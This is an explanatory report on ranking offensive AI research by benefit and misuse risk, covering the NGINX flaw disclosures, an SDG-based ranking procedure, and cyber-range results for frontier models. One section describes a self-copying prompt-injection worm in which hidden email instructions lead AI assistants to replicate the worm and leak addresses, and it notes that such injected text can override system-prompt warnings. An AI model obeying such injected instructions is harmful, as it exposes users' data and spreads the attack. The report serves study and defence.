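# Weighing societal benefit against misuse risk when ranking research on offensive AI capabilities

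## What is offensive AI research, and why rank it?

Offensive AI research involves building and studying AI systems that can carry out steps of an attack, mostly on computers. Some projects build programs that search software for flaws or write code to exploit them. Others only measure how well existing AI models do these things. Security companies, universities, AI laboratories and government agencies all do this work, much of it for defence. A bank could use a system that finds a way into its servers to fix the weakness, but a thief could use the same system to break in. Research whose results can be used both to protect and to harm is called *dual-use research*.

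No funder or laboratory can pursue every idea of this kind, and some ideas are much more dangerous than others. Deciding which projects should go first means weighing what society would gain from each against what it would risk. That requires a rough understanding of how software flaws are found and what happens to them afterwards.

### From flaw to fix

NGINX is a web server, the program that receives a browser's request and sends back the page. About 225 million websites run on it (Jones, *Critical remote code execution flaws found in Nginx web server*, 2026). In autumn 2026 several teams found *vulnerabilities* in it, which are flaws that an attacker can use. *Disclosing an Internet Breaker* (Leano, 2026) gives a timeline for five of them, written on behalf of Xint, a security company whose product uses AI to look for such flaws.

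Two Xint researchers found the first flaw in mid-September, using AI and a *scaffold* they had built (the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and checks). The company built their method into its product. A colleague, Tim Becker, then ran the product without guidance on about 50,000 lines of NGINX code. He expected little, because NGINX is known for being unusually well maintained. Within 90 minutes, it had found four more critical flaws. Xint's timeline dates the discovery of the whole set to 11 October. As far as Xint knew, they were all *zero-days* on that day, meaning vulnerabilities unknown to those who could fix them.

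A suspected flaw may turn out to be harmless, so researchers test it by writing an *exploit*, a working method or program that takes advantage of it. Becker gave the findings to a language model and had a rough demonstration of each in under ten minutes. Over the next few days, the researchers turned these into full exploits and combined them with a separate flaw in the Linux operating system, which gave them complete control of the test machine.

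Xint reported the flaws on 16 October to F5, the company behind NGINX, through the reporting service HackerOne. HackerOne finished checking them on 20 October, and the reports reached the NGINX developers a week later. On 10 November the developers asked Xint to test their *patch*, the software change that removes a vulnerability, which it did the same day. F5 released the patch on 18 November, 38 days after the automated search had found the flaws in an hour and a half.

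Even then the websites were not safe, because a patch protects a machine only once someone installs it. Otto (2026), in *It’s NGINX’s turn to cause vulnpocalypse headaches*, cited a count by Xint in which 98.9% of 11.94 million NGINX machines ran an affected version. That figure overstates the exposure, because some of those machines had the vulnerable features switched off and others may have received the fix without their version number changing. But the researchers had published working exploits together with the patches, so attackers and administrators now had the same information and were racing each other. CERT-EU's *Critical vulnerabilities in Nginx* (2026), an official advisory from that day, urged administrators to update quickly and noted that nobody had yet reported a real attack.

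An earlier case, in spring 2026, went worse. The company Theori used its own AI platform, also called Xint, to find a flaw in Linux that it named "Copy Fail". UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* dates the report to the Linux security team to 23 March, the patch in the main Linux code to 1 April, and public disclosure to 29 April. Theori published an exploit with the disclosure. On 1 May the US cyber security agency added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to use, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026). CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* reported that hundreds more exploits, most of them copies of the first, were circulating within five days of disclosure. However, attackers needed some access to a machine before they could use the flaw.

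A flaw can remain open on a great many computers weeks after a patch is released. In this case, the patch came four weeks before the disclosure, but most people run Linux in a packaged version from a supplier, and each supplier has to pass the patch on. CyberScoop wrote that the major suppliers had done so before the disclosure, whereas Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* found that some had not. The Canadian agency also told administrators to check that the update was in use and to restart their machines if necessary.

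### Why the same agent serves both sides

Xint's product needed nothing that an attacker lacks. NGINX is open-source, so anyone can read its code and run a copy, and the search for flaws is the same whether a defender or an attacker runs it. *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in NGINX* (Ohfeld and Schwartz, 2026) reported that five groups, including Xint, had independently found the same two flaws, one of which had been in the code since 2015. Since five groups of defenders could find them, an attacker probably could too.

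Attackers sometimes find a flaw before defenders do. Big Sleep is Google's *agent* for finding vulnerabilities. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a command line. Google's *A summer of security* describes how Big Sleep, with help from the company's threat intelligence staff, found a critical flaw in the database program SQLite that only attackers had known about.

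The two uses differ in whether the system's owner has given permission and in what happens after a weakness is found. Defenders have long used *penetration testing*, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) presents AI agents as the natural extension of this practice. The owner's agent reports the weaknesses it finds, while an attacker's agent uses them to steal data or shut the system down. If a criminal group had held Xint's results on 11 October and kept them secret, NGINX's users would have had no patch until another team found the flaws.

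According to the same paper, an agent can also probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so small and unusual systems that were once not worth a skilled attacker's time become worth attacking. The owners of those systems could run agents too, if they have someone to act on the results. The *offence-defence balance* is how much a development helps attackers compared with defenders. It depends on who gets the agent first and how quickly people install patches, as well as on the agent itself.

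### How wide the term is

People use "offensive AI" to mean more than breaking into computers. *SoK* (Schröer, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest survey of the subject. Its title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of paper that organizes scattered research. It covers any use of AI that violates security or privacy, with risks to people as well as to systems. Schröer and colleagues suspected that no single community had the full picture, so they applied one set of criteria to 95 research papers, 38 briefings from industry events such as Black Hat, 549 survey responses and the opinions of 12 experts. They found some harmful uses that earlier academic work had missed.

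Other definitions are broader. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes autonomous weapons and faked videos used in influence campaigns. *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (Girhepuje, Verma and Raina, 2024) also includes attacks *on* AI systems, such as tampering with the data from which a model learns. The definition determines which projects are ranked against each other. Comparing two hacking tools is hard, and comparing a hacking tool with a voice-cloning program is harder because their victims, harms and remedies all differ. The proposals for ranking and most of the evidence concern cyber security, so this report uses *offensive AI capability* more narrowly, to mean an AI system's ability to carry out steps of an attack on computer systems.

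### What a project leaves behind

*Misuse risk* is the likelihood that people use a result to do harm, multiplied by the size of the harm. In a hypothetical example, a one-in-ten chance of contributing to $100 million of damage is a risk of $10 million, and so is a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to $10 billion. Both factors depend heavily on what the project produces.

A single finding, such as one NGINX flaw with its exploit, threatens a particular set of machines, and the threat shrinks as their owners install the patch. A tool stays useful for longer because it can be applied to other programs. Patching NGINX removed five flaws but did not make Xint's search method any less effective. Anyone who has such a scaffold can also use it with a stronger model when one becomes available.

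Trained models are the hardest to take back, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone can keep a copy. Many models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* warns that attackers can easily undo this training. A company that keeps the weights private and offers the model over the internet has more control, because it can watch for abuse and close accounts.

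A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a way of scoring them. The tasks are often *capture-the-flag challenges*, hacking exercises in which the solver breaks a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. Benchmark scores can't be used directly to attack a system, but a criminal can use them to choose the model that hacks best, and a developer can train a model on the tasks until it improves. These differences in risk between types of research are only tendencies, since a finding in equipment that nobody can update may do more damage than a mediocre tool.

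### Three decisions, and who takes them

Arguments about dangerous research often conflate three decisions: whether to do the work, whether to publish it, and who may use the result. In the NGINX case, Xint made these decisions separately. It chose to search the code, then stayed silent until F5 had a patch, and published its exploits when the patch came out. (It had found a critical flaw in another program at about the same time, and in late November it still would not name the program because no patch was out.) Xint offers the search tool itself as a commercial product. A critic may be right that publishing a working exploit on the day of the patch is reckless, but that isn't a reason against looking for the flaw.

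Researchers and their employers choose projects, and funders decide which to pay for. The researchers and the laboratory usually decide whether to publish, though a funder can attach conditions. The laboratory also controls access to any model or tool it keeps on its own machines. Governments influence project choice, publication and access, because they commission some of this research and can restrict the rest by law.

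Ranking is part of the first decision, but it depends on the other two. A tool that will go only to vetted defenders carries less misuse risk than the same tool on a public website, so anyone ranking a project has to guess how its makers will release it. They also have to guess its *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happens with the project and what would happen without it. When five groups find the same flaw, each group's work adds less benefit and less risk than it seems to.

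Funders would still need to rank projects even if the most dangerous ones were banned. They would normally have more acceptable proposals than money, and few specialists could carry them out. The people who check and fix the flaws that AI finds are also short of time. Finding the NGINX flaws took 90 minutes, but checking and repairing them took people at three organisations more than five weeks. As AI finds more flaws, they all compete for the same maintainers' attention. A funder that doesn't rank proposals by benefit and risk will still favour some over others, perhaps because they are fashionable or easy to publish.

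### Where the question came from

The call to let misuse risk influence the choice of research projects dates from February 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues) described how criminals and states might use AI to cause harm. Its 26 authors, from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, wrote it after a workshop in Oxford. Their second recommendation was that AI researchers take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and let the possibility of misuse affect their research priorities, for example by thinking through the likely applications of different projects before deciding which to take up. People at the workshop had worried that technical researchers avoided the subject for fear of damaging the field's reputation and funding.

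Under a separate heading on publication and access, Brundage and colleagues asked whether some results should be assessed for risk before publication, and whether some work should be shared only among trusted organisations. But their first recommendation was that policymakers should not impede research unless the benefits were large enough to justify it.

They called the report exploratory and avoided highly specific proposals. A researcher who accepted the recommendation would still have had to work out how much benefit makes up for a given risk, and how to measure each. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) addressed that problem using the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as its standard. All UN member states adopted these 17 goals and their 169 targets in 2015, with 2030 as the target year.

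## How does a ranking by the UN Sustainable Development Goals work?

Ryan Marinelli of the University of Oslo published *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* in April 2025. The short paper starts from the high cost of hiring human experts for penetration testing, which leads some organisations to knowingly accept risks that a test would have exposed. AI that imitated the experts could make testing affordable, but criminals might get hold of it and use it to attack on a large scale. Marinelli wanted to determine which tools researchers should build given both possibilities, and appealed to "the principle of the greatest good".

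The paper does not number its steps, but the argument follows this procedure:

1. Choose the lines of research to compare.
2. Pick the Sustainable Development Goals that are relevant to them.
3. Judge whether each line would advance each of those goals.
4. Judge how dangerous each line is.
5. Give priority to the line that does most for the goals at a risk worth taking.

Marinelli chose the SDGs because leaders from very different societies had already agreed on them, so a ranking based on them can start without a dispute over what counts as a benefit. Marinelli uses three of the 17 goals to compare two lines of research. The first is agents that solve capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which Marinelli also calls vulnerability detection agents. The second is AI-powered malware, software made for malicious purposes such as spying on a target or stealing passwords.

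### The two candidates under three goals

Goal 9, on industry, innovation and infrastructure, includes a target for reliable infrastructure. An agent that can solve CTF challenges could help owners find and fix flaws in their computer systems before an attack. Marinelli considered research on such agents "well grounded" in Goal 9. Malware research fared worse because malware is meant to disrupt and destroy infrastructure. Marinelli argued that malware research should take a different direction if it aims to stress-test networks where skilled intruders go unnoticed. Work on attacking AI systems had also advanced further than work on protecting them.

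Goal 16 concerns peace, justice and strong institutions. Marinelli connected it to cyber security through data breaches, using the example of the US tax authority's "Get Transcript" service, which showed people their tax records after they answered some personal questions. Attackers who already knew enough about a victim could answer the questions, then use what they learned from the records to request the victim's tax returns. Each leak therefore makes the next one easier. Agents that find weaknesses early would interrupt this process and help people trust the institutions that hold their data. Malware research can alert administrators to a particular attack, but they usually respond by adding a warning to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and attackers can write text that overrides such warnings.

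Goal 17, on partnerships, covers international cooperation and resources for achieving the other goals. Marinelli argued that CTF agents support this goal too, because secure systems help transactions flow smoothly and give people confidence in institutions. This is largely the benefit already claimed under Goals 9 and 16, so it adds little to the case. Marinelli found it hard to see any contribution from malware.

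### The email worm

Marinelli also ran an experiment on malware. In 2024, the researchers Cohen, Bitton and Nassi had built a *worm* (malware that copies itself from one system to the next) that spread through AI email assistants. The worm was a set of instructions hidden in an email. When an assistant answered a message, it looked up relevant old emails and passed them to a language model. If one of them contained the worm, the model followed the instructions by copying the worm into its reply and leaking email addresses. The recipient's assistant could then repeat the process.

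Marinelli rebuilt the attack with Falcon3, an open model from December 2024, and the collection of Hillary Clinton's emails that the original researchers had used. Marinelli first tested whether the worm's text stood out from the other emails. A smaller model converted each email into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The worm's embedding was among those of ordinary emails, close to some about Libya, which would make it harder for a filter to catch than if it were far from the rest.

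The second test examined the activations inside Falcon3. Activations are the numbers a language model computes as it passes text through a stack of blocks, each of which transforms the output of the one before. When Falcon3 processed the worm, its activations stayed nearly flat through most of the stack and spiked only in the last block. The spikes appeared to match the words carrying the worm's instructions, and the pattern differed clearly from the one for a harmless email. Marinelli concluded that a detector might work at that block. The paper therefore recommends more *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how models work internally, before anyone develops stronger attacks.

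This is weak evidence about detection. Marinelli compared the worm with only one harmless email, and malice isn't the only difference between them. For example, the worm also includes an instruction for the model to play a role. A harmless email full of instructions might produce the same spikes. Marinelli didn't train a classifier on the embeddings either, so the claim that one would perform poorly is a guess based on the position of the worm's embedding. The paper states that the attack still works on recent systems but gives no success rate.

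### OpenAI's four levels

Marinelli judged risk using a scale from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which sets out four levels of cyber security risk according to what a model can do. OpenAI designed the framework for catastrophes, which it defined as events that cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or that kill or severely harm many people.

| Level | What the model can do |
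|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers, if at all, only with tasks other than programming, such as translation |
| Medium | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by more than doubling their speed |
| High | Develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation of this kind from a detailed plan |
| Critical | Develops working zero-day exploits across all software projects without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |

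Under these rules, OpenAI could release a model only if the model rated Medium or lower with its safeguards in place. The company left vulnerability discovery out of the scale because it held that the harm comes from building and using an exploit. That exclusion helps any candidate that only detects flaws, but agents that solve CTF challenges also exploit them. When OpenAI (2025) tested GPT-4.5 on over 100 public challenges, it described them as tests of both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Most of them required chaining at least two exploitation steps.

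Marinelli took GPT-4.5's results as the state of the art. With 12 attempts at each challenge, the model solved 53% of those at high-school level, 16% at college level and 2% at professional level. OpenAI rated it Low. Marinelli agreed that the data supported this, but objected that the rating left out Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that does multi-step research on the internet and runs on a different model, o3.

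The paper understated the objection. OpenAI had written that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and that it trailed several of the company's other systems on most of these risk tests. According to OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, the deep research agent solved 82%, 55% and 47% of the challenges at the three levels without internet access. It scored higher with access, but mostly because it found published solutions. OpenAI had therefore already rated a stronger system Medium when Marinelli called CTF agents "generally low risk".

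Marinelli also criticised the framework because OpenAI had written the rules and applied them to its own products without outside agreement, so business interests could influence the ratings. Marinelli was particularly worried about attacks on compiled programs, where people struggle to keep track of low-level details and AI might outdo them. Developers were already combining agents into teams that found and exploited flaws. If some of that work would be rated High, OpenAI's scale no longer matched what people were doing.

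The paper argues for broad goals over precise definitions because attackers and defenders constantly adapt to each other, and Marinelli expected exact criteria to go out of date. The SDGs could serve as "a guiding light rather than a concrete plan".

The prediction about exact criteria came true within weeks. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four levels with two, High and Critical, so "low risk" no longer corresponded to any level on the company's scale. Vague goals have the opposite problem, though. Resilient infrastructure is just as desirable when an agent solves 2% of professional challenges as when it solves all of them, so the goal can't tell a funder when the agent has become too dangerous. (The SDGs have other weaknesses as a measure of benefit, which the next section covers.)

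### What the verdict rests on

Marinelli concludes that CTF agents should be a priority because they support the goals and their risk is generally low. The paper acknowledges that some agents were on course to produce exploits that people would struggle to counter. It calls malware too dangerous to justify and recommends defensive work and interpretability research first.

The procedure assigns no scores. Marinelli judged benefits by the SDGs and risks by a company's framework, with no common unit or weights. This did not affect which project came first, because CTF agents did best on both benefit and risk and so would have led under any weighting. The choice is harder when the more useful project is also the more dangerous one. A funder would then need to know how much benefit makes up for a given risk, which the procedure does not specify.

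OpenAI's scale also fits the malware candidate badly, because it rates how much a model helps an attacker, and in the worm experiment the model was the target. The worm was a passage of text that anyone could paste into an email. Marinelli wrote that malware carries significant risk under OpenAI's framework, but never assigned the worm a level.

The experiment measured how hard the worm is to detect, so it doesn't fill this gap. A worm that nobody notices but that leaks only a few addresses may do less harm than a conspicuous one that wipes a hospital's records. To estimate the harm, Marinelli would have needed to know how fast the worm spreads, how many people use assistants of this kind and what damage an attacker could do with it. The paper doesn't estimate the likelihood of misuse or the size of the harm for either candidate.

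Marinelli also treats the two candidates unequally, judging CTF agents mostly by what defenders would do with them and malware mostly by what attackers would. Under Goal 16, for instance, the agents get credit because defenders could use them to prevent data breaches. But attackers could also use them to cause breaches, and an even-handed assessment would count that against the agents under the same goal. Marinelli discusses criminal use elsewhere in the paper but leaves it out of the judgements on the goals.

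Malware research can also help defenders. For example, Marinelli's experiment, which involved rebuilding a worm and putting the code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, produced a clue about how to detect such attacks. Taken literally, the verdict would class this experiment as too dangerous to justify. The category "AI malware" is too broad because it covers both reproducing a known attack to study defences and inventing a new one, which differ greatly in benefit and risk.

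### From school exercises to a hardened network

For a few months after the paper appeared, the low rating for CTF agents still looked reasonable. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make the company's open model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as possible before its release. To maximise the cyber risk, they trained it to solve CTF challenges. The trained model still performed worse than o3, which was itself below the High level. This is close to a direct test of Marinelli's preferred candidate. The result supports the low rating for 2025, but the method raises a problem for the verdict, since the researchers chose CTF training as their way to increase the danger. The security company Irregular similarly found GPT-5 smarter than earlier models but not yet a dependable offensive tool.

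Scores then rose quickly, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November on a CTF exercise, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). These figures aren't directly comparable with the ones from February, which OpenAI split into three levels of difficulty. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

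By then the exercises were becoming a poor guide to how a model would perform in a real attack. OpenAI had pointed out in the *Deep research system card* that a CTF challenge is a single, well-defined task with a hint, and that the solver knows a vulnerability is there. Real attackers must chain several weaknesses together, avoid detection and work out which of many openings matter. Testers therefore turned to *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end.

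The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a cyber range called "The Last Ones" that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. Mythos averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that Mythos was also the first model to finish every task in CyBench, a capture-the-flag benchmark.

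Digital Today reported average success rates of 68.6% for Mythos and 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on AISI's hardest CTF tasks. GPT-5.5 solved one of the tasks in less than 11 minutes, while AISI estimated that a human expert might need about 12 hours.

In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating, Critical, which no model had received before. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why. One test used 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra wrote exploits for these flaws far more successfully than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days. Specialists then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a prepared page, and it combined several operating-system flaws to turn an ordinary user's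 access into full control.

The definition of "Critical" had changed since Marinelli used the scale, however. The 2023 definition required zero-day exploits across *all* software projects, whereas the 2026 definition requires them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The alternative condition, producing a new kind of attack when given only a general goal, stayed almost the same. Astra might not have met the older zero-day requirement, so part of the difference between Low in 2025 and Critical in 2026 comes from the new definition.

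*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, used challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in Elite, the top category.

The strongest evidence came on 1 December 2026, from a cyber range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately include a way to break in.

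Zorz (2026) described the test in more detail in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Each model started on a machine on this network, without a valid login, and had to obtain a password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research section's main administrator account. Without instructions on how to proceed, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, well over the five in Constantin's headline, and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

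The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Automatic protection software ran on the machines, but no person or AI system was there to respond to an attack.
- A Windows feature that protects login details was off, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The machines' patches dated from before September 2026.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones.

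The network was also unlike those of most organisations because it was small and had no cloud services or real users. These conditions make it hard to estimate how often the models would succeed against a real company with people defending its network. The conditions matter less for comparing the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. AISI also noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results.

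### Which part of the verdict survives

The description "generally low risk" no longer holds. Marinelli presented it as a feature of a type of research, but it depended on how well models performed in early 2025, and Deep Research had already made it doubtful. Twenty months later, general-purpose models had the skills that CTF challenges test and could use them against a hardened network.

However, OpenAI's rating and AISI's tests measure what a model can do. Misuse risk also depends on who can use the model and what they do with it, and OpenAI restricted access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. The results show that the potential for harm rose steeply, but they don't estimate the harm itself.

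The judgement about benefits holds up better. Marinelli argued that CTF agents would make penetration testing cheap, and an agent that can break into a hardened network for $168 is a stronger example than any available in 2025. But CTF agents no longer rank better on both benefit and risk. They have become both more useful and more dangerous, and the procedure gives no answer in that case. OpenAI's framework can't supply the missing comparison because it leaves out benefits. The *Deep research system card* mentions that the company was measuring the value of these capabilities to defenders, but adds that this had no effect on the risk level.

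The choice of candidates is also out of date. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in areas such as programming and autonomy. If that's right, a funder who ranks CTF agents high or low has less influence over the capability than Marinelli assumed, because much of it will come from work that nobody would list as offensive research. The funder can still choose between narrower projects, such as a scaffold for finding flaws or a new set of challenges, so a ranking would have to compare those.

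Marinelli's advice to put defence and interpretability ahead of new malware has held up best. It relies on the claim that attacks on AI systems had outpaced the defences, and the CTF results don't undermine that. But CTF solvers and malware generators are now much harder to tell apart. The Astra models wrote their own attack tools during the Zero Energy test, and an agent that can do that may well be able to write malware. In the paper's ranking, such an agent would come first as a CTF solver but be rejected as a source of malware.

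## How well do the Sustainable Development Goals measure the benefit?

*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* judged benefits by the broad themes of three Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). The United Nations has also published specific commitments and statistics under each theme, and anyone measuring benefit with the SDGs has to start with those.

### Goals, targets and indicators

Each goal is a general aim, such as healthy lives for people of all ages (Goal 3). Each goal has more specific *targets*. Target 3.6, for example, was to halve deaths and injuries on the roads by 2020. Each target has one or more *indicators*, the statistics that show whether countries are making progress. The indicator for target 3.6 is the death rate from road traffic injuries. The United Nations' *SDG Indicators* lists 234 different indicators, but the full list has 251 entries because 13 of them appear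 under more than one target.

Six targets come closest to cyber security. The United Nations' *Global indicator framework for the Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) gives their wording and indicators.

| Target | What states agreed to do | What the indicators count |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | Develop "quality, reliable, sustainable and resilient infrastructure" | Rural people living within 2 km of an all-season road; passengers and freight carried |
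| 16.4 | Reduce illegal flows of money and arms, recover stolen assets and "combat all forms of organized crime" | Value of illegal financial flows; share of seized arms whose origin authorities have traced |
| 16.a | Strengthen national institutions to "prevent violence and combat terrorism and crime" | Whether a country has an independent human rights institution |
| 17.6 | Improve cooperation on, and access to, "science, technology and innovation" | Fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people |
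| 17.7 | Spread "environmentally sound technologies" to developing countries | Funding for such technologies |
| 17.8 | Build up technology in the least developed countries, especially information and communications technology | Share of people using the internet |

None of these indicators measures cyber security. Suppose an AI agent finds a flaw that would have let criminals shut down a country's ports, and the port authority fixes it in time. Freight volumes stay the same, so the official statistics for Goal 9 don't show the benefit. The broadband and internet indicators rise as more people connect, whether or not their connections are secure.

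The nearest indicator elsewhere in the list is 11.5.3, which covers damage to critical infrastructure and interruptions of basic services only when disasters cause them. A ransomware attack that interrupted a hospital's services would count only if the government classed the attack as a disaster.

Member states may add national and regional indicators, so a country could count the days on which cyberattacks closed its hospitals, which would help funders there. But if each country chose its own cyber statistics, the measure would lose the common standard that made the SDGs attractive. Goh and Vinuesa (2021) supported a bigger change, an eighteenth goal on digital technologies, in *Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals*.

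### The case for using them anyway

Every UN member state adopted the SDGs, so they have far broader backing than any company's risk framework. The General Assembly also accepted the indicators without a vote (United Nations, 2017).

The goals also direct attention to people who buy little security software. Several targets name the least developed countries, and the UN wants statistics broken down by income, sex, age and disability where relevant. In 2025, 34% of people in the least developed countries were online, compared with 74% worldwide (United Nations, *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026*, 2026). A funder who follows commercial demand will tend to protect banks before rural clinics, perhaps without noticing.

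A third advantage of the SDGs is their breadth, particularly compared with a national security assessment. An intelligence agency might regard a secret flaw in a phone as an asset, but the flaw also threatens any journalist whose government uses it. Target 16.10, which covers public access to information and fundamental freedoms, gives an assessor a reason to count that threat.

States agreed that each aim of the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) was desirable, but not on how much of one to give up for another, which is the judgement a ranking requires. Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020), in *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, called the SDGs "a political compromise" and wanted people to use them alongside other international agreements, including those on human rights.

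The agreement has also weakened since 2015. According to a report by the UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network, summarised in the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026), most states remain committed, but a few, most notably the United States, now actively oppose the whole approach. This matters here because several of the leading AI laboratories are American. A private funder can still adopt the goals whatever its government thinks, but it can no longer say that every government supports them.

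### Which goals does a project serve?

Before assessors can credit a project under a goal, they have to decide that it belongs there. The most systematic attempt to do this for AI as a whole is the study by Vinuesa and colleagues. The ten authors, from engineering and the natural and social sciences, acted as the experts themselves. They looked for published evidence that AI could help or hinder each of the 169 targets.

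One or more authors searched the literature for each goal. A reviewer who had not taken part in the search then challenged the links they found, and the group discussed them until it agreed. The authors accepted published work on real or laboratory applications, reports from bodies such as the UN, and documented commercial products, but not media reports or educated guesses. A single study was enough to establish a link.

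"The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals" found that AI could help with 134 of the goals' 169 targets (79%) and hinder 59 (35%). Some targets are in both groups. For instance, AI can help governments find areas of extreme poverty in satellite images, but automation can also raise the qualifications that jobs require, leaving poor people further behind.

Vinuesa and colleagues then weighted the studies by the strength of their evidence. A study with strong data that might apply generally counted as 1, one with data of limited reach as 0.75, an anecdotal one as 0.5 and a speculative one as 0.25. For each target they used only the best study on each side. This reduced the helpful share to 71% and the harmful share to 23%, so the evidence of harm was weaker on average. They warned against finding this reassuring, because researchers and companies have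 an interest in publishing good results and harm can take longer to appear.

The procedure is careful, but the result depends on how AI and a link are defined. In a 2019 preprint, Vinuesa and colleagues used a different definition of AI and got different counts, with 128 helpful and 58 harmful links. A stricter test of what counts as a link changes the result far more. *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people*, a systematic review, linked a use of AI to a goal only if the use directly affected that goal. It placed 44.4% of uses under Goal 9, 5.8% under Goal 16 and 0.3% under Goal 17. None fell under Goal 1 (poverty), Goal 6 (water) or Goal 7 (energy), whereas Vinuesa and colleagues had found that AI could help with every target in those three goals. The two studies counted different things, so they don't contradict each other. But a funder could cite Vinuesa and colleagues to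 argue that AI research serves the poor, or the review to argue that it doesn't.

Databases that sort research papers by goal have the same problem. In 2020, Armitage, Lorenz and Mikki, of the University of Bergen, wrote their own search terms for six of the goals and compared the results with those of the publisher Elsevier. The two searches were meant to find the same research but found few of the same papers, and countries ranked differently depending on which was used.

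Keywords can also mislead in simpler ways. In *Good AI for Good*, Theodorou, Nieves and Dignum (2022) searched ten AI strategies and guidelines for words associated with each goal. Their list for Goal 4, education, included "training" and "development", which in a document about AI often refer to building models. "Fairness" was on the list for Goal 16 but not on the lists for Goal 5, gender equality, or Goal 10, inequality, so a strategy that discussed fairness to women could score nothing under Goal 5. The researchers acknowledged that such a search finds only the synonyms its designers thought of.

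A funder can reduce the arbitrariness by fixing the rules before reading any proposals and having an outsider challenge each link, as Vinuesa and colleagues did. Two assessors who follow the same rules should then reach similar answers, but their agreement wouldn't show that the rules were right. A permissive rule is particularly unhelpful for cyber security because hospitals, schools, water companies and power stations all run on software. Almost any security project would qualify under almost any goal, so the assignments would barely distinguish one project from another.

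### When the goals conflict

Progress towards one goal can hold back another. In *Map the interactions between Sustainable Development Goals* (2016), Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck proposed a seven-point scale for describing such relationships.

| Score | Name | Effect of progress on one goal |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | Indivisible | It is inseparable from progress on the other |
| +2 | Reinforcing | It directly helps the other |
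| +1 | Enabling | It creates conditions that help the other |
| 0 | Consistent | It makes no significant difference to the other |
| −1 | Constraining | It limits the options for pursuing the other |
| −2 | Counteracting | It works against the other |
| −3 | Cancelling | It makes the other impossible to reach |

One of their examples of cancelling was complete public transparency, which is incompatible with national security. Publishing an exploit creates a milder version of this conflict. It serves public access to information under target 16.10, but before a patch exists it also helps the criminals whom target 16.4 is meant to stop. The interaction might rate −2 on the day someone finds the flaw. The rating would move towards zero as owners install the patch, and could even become positive if the publicity persuaded slow administrators to act.

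Connecting more people in the least developed countries to the internet advances target 17.8, but it also gives criminals more victims if nobody pays for security at the same time. The score therefore depends on a budget decision. Nilsson and colleagues stressed that interactions between goals vary with place, time, technology and government policy, so a pair of goals has no permanent score.

The scale helps find conflicts early, while a laboratory can still change the project, for instance by holding back the exploit until most owners have installed the patch. It doesn't settle the conflicts that remain, because a score of −2 between two goals measures how badly they conflict but not which should take priority.

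### Weights, sizes and counterfactuals

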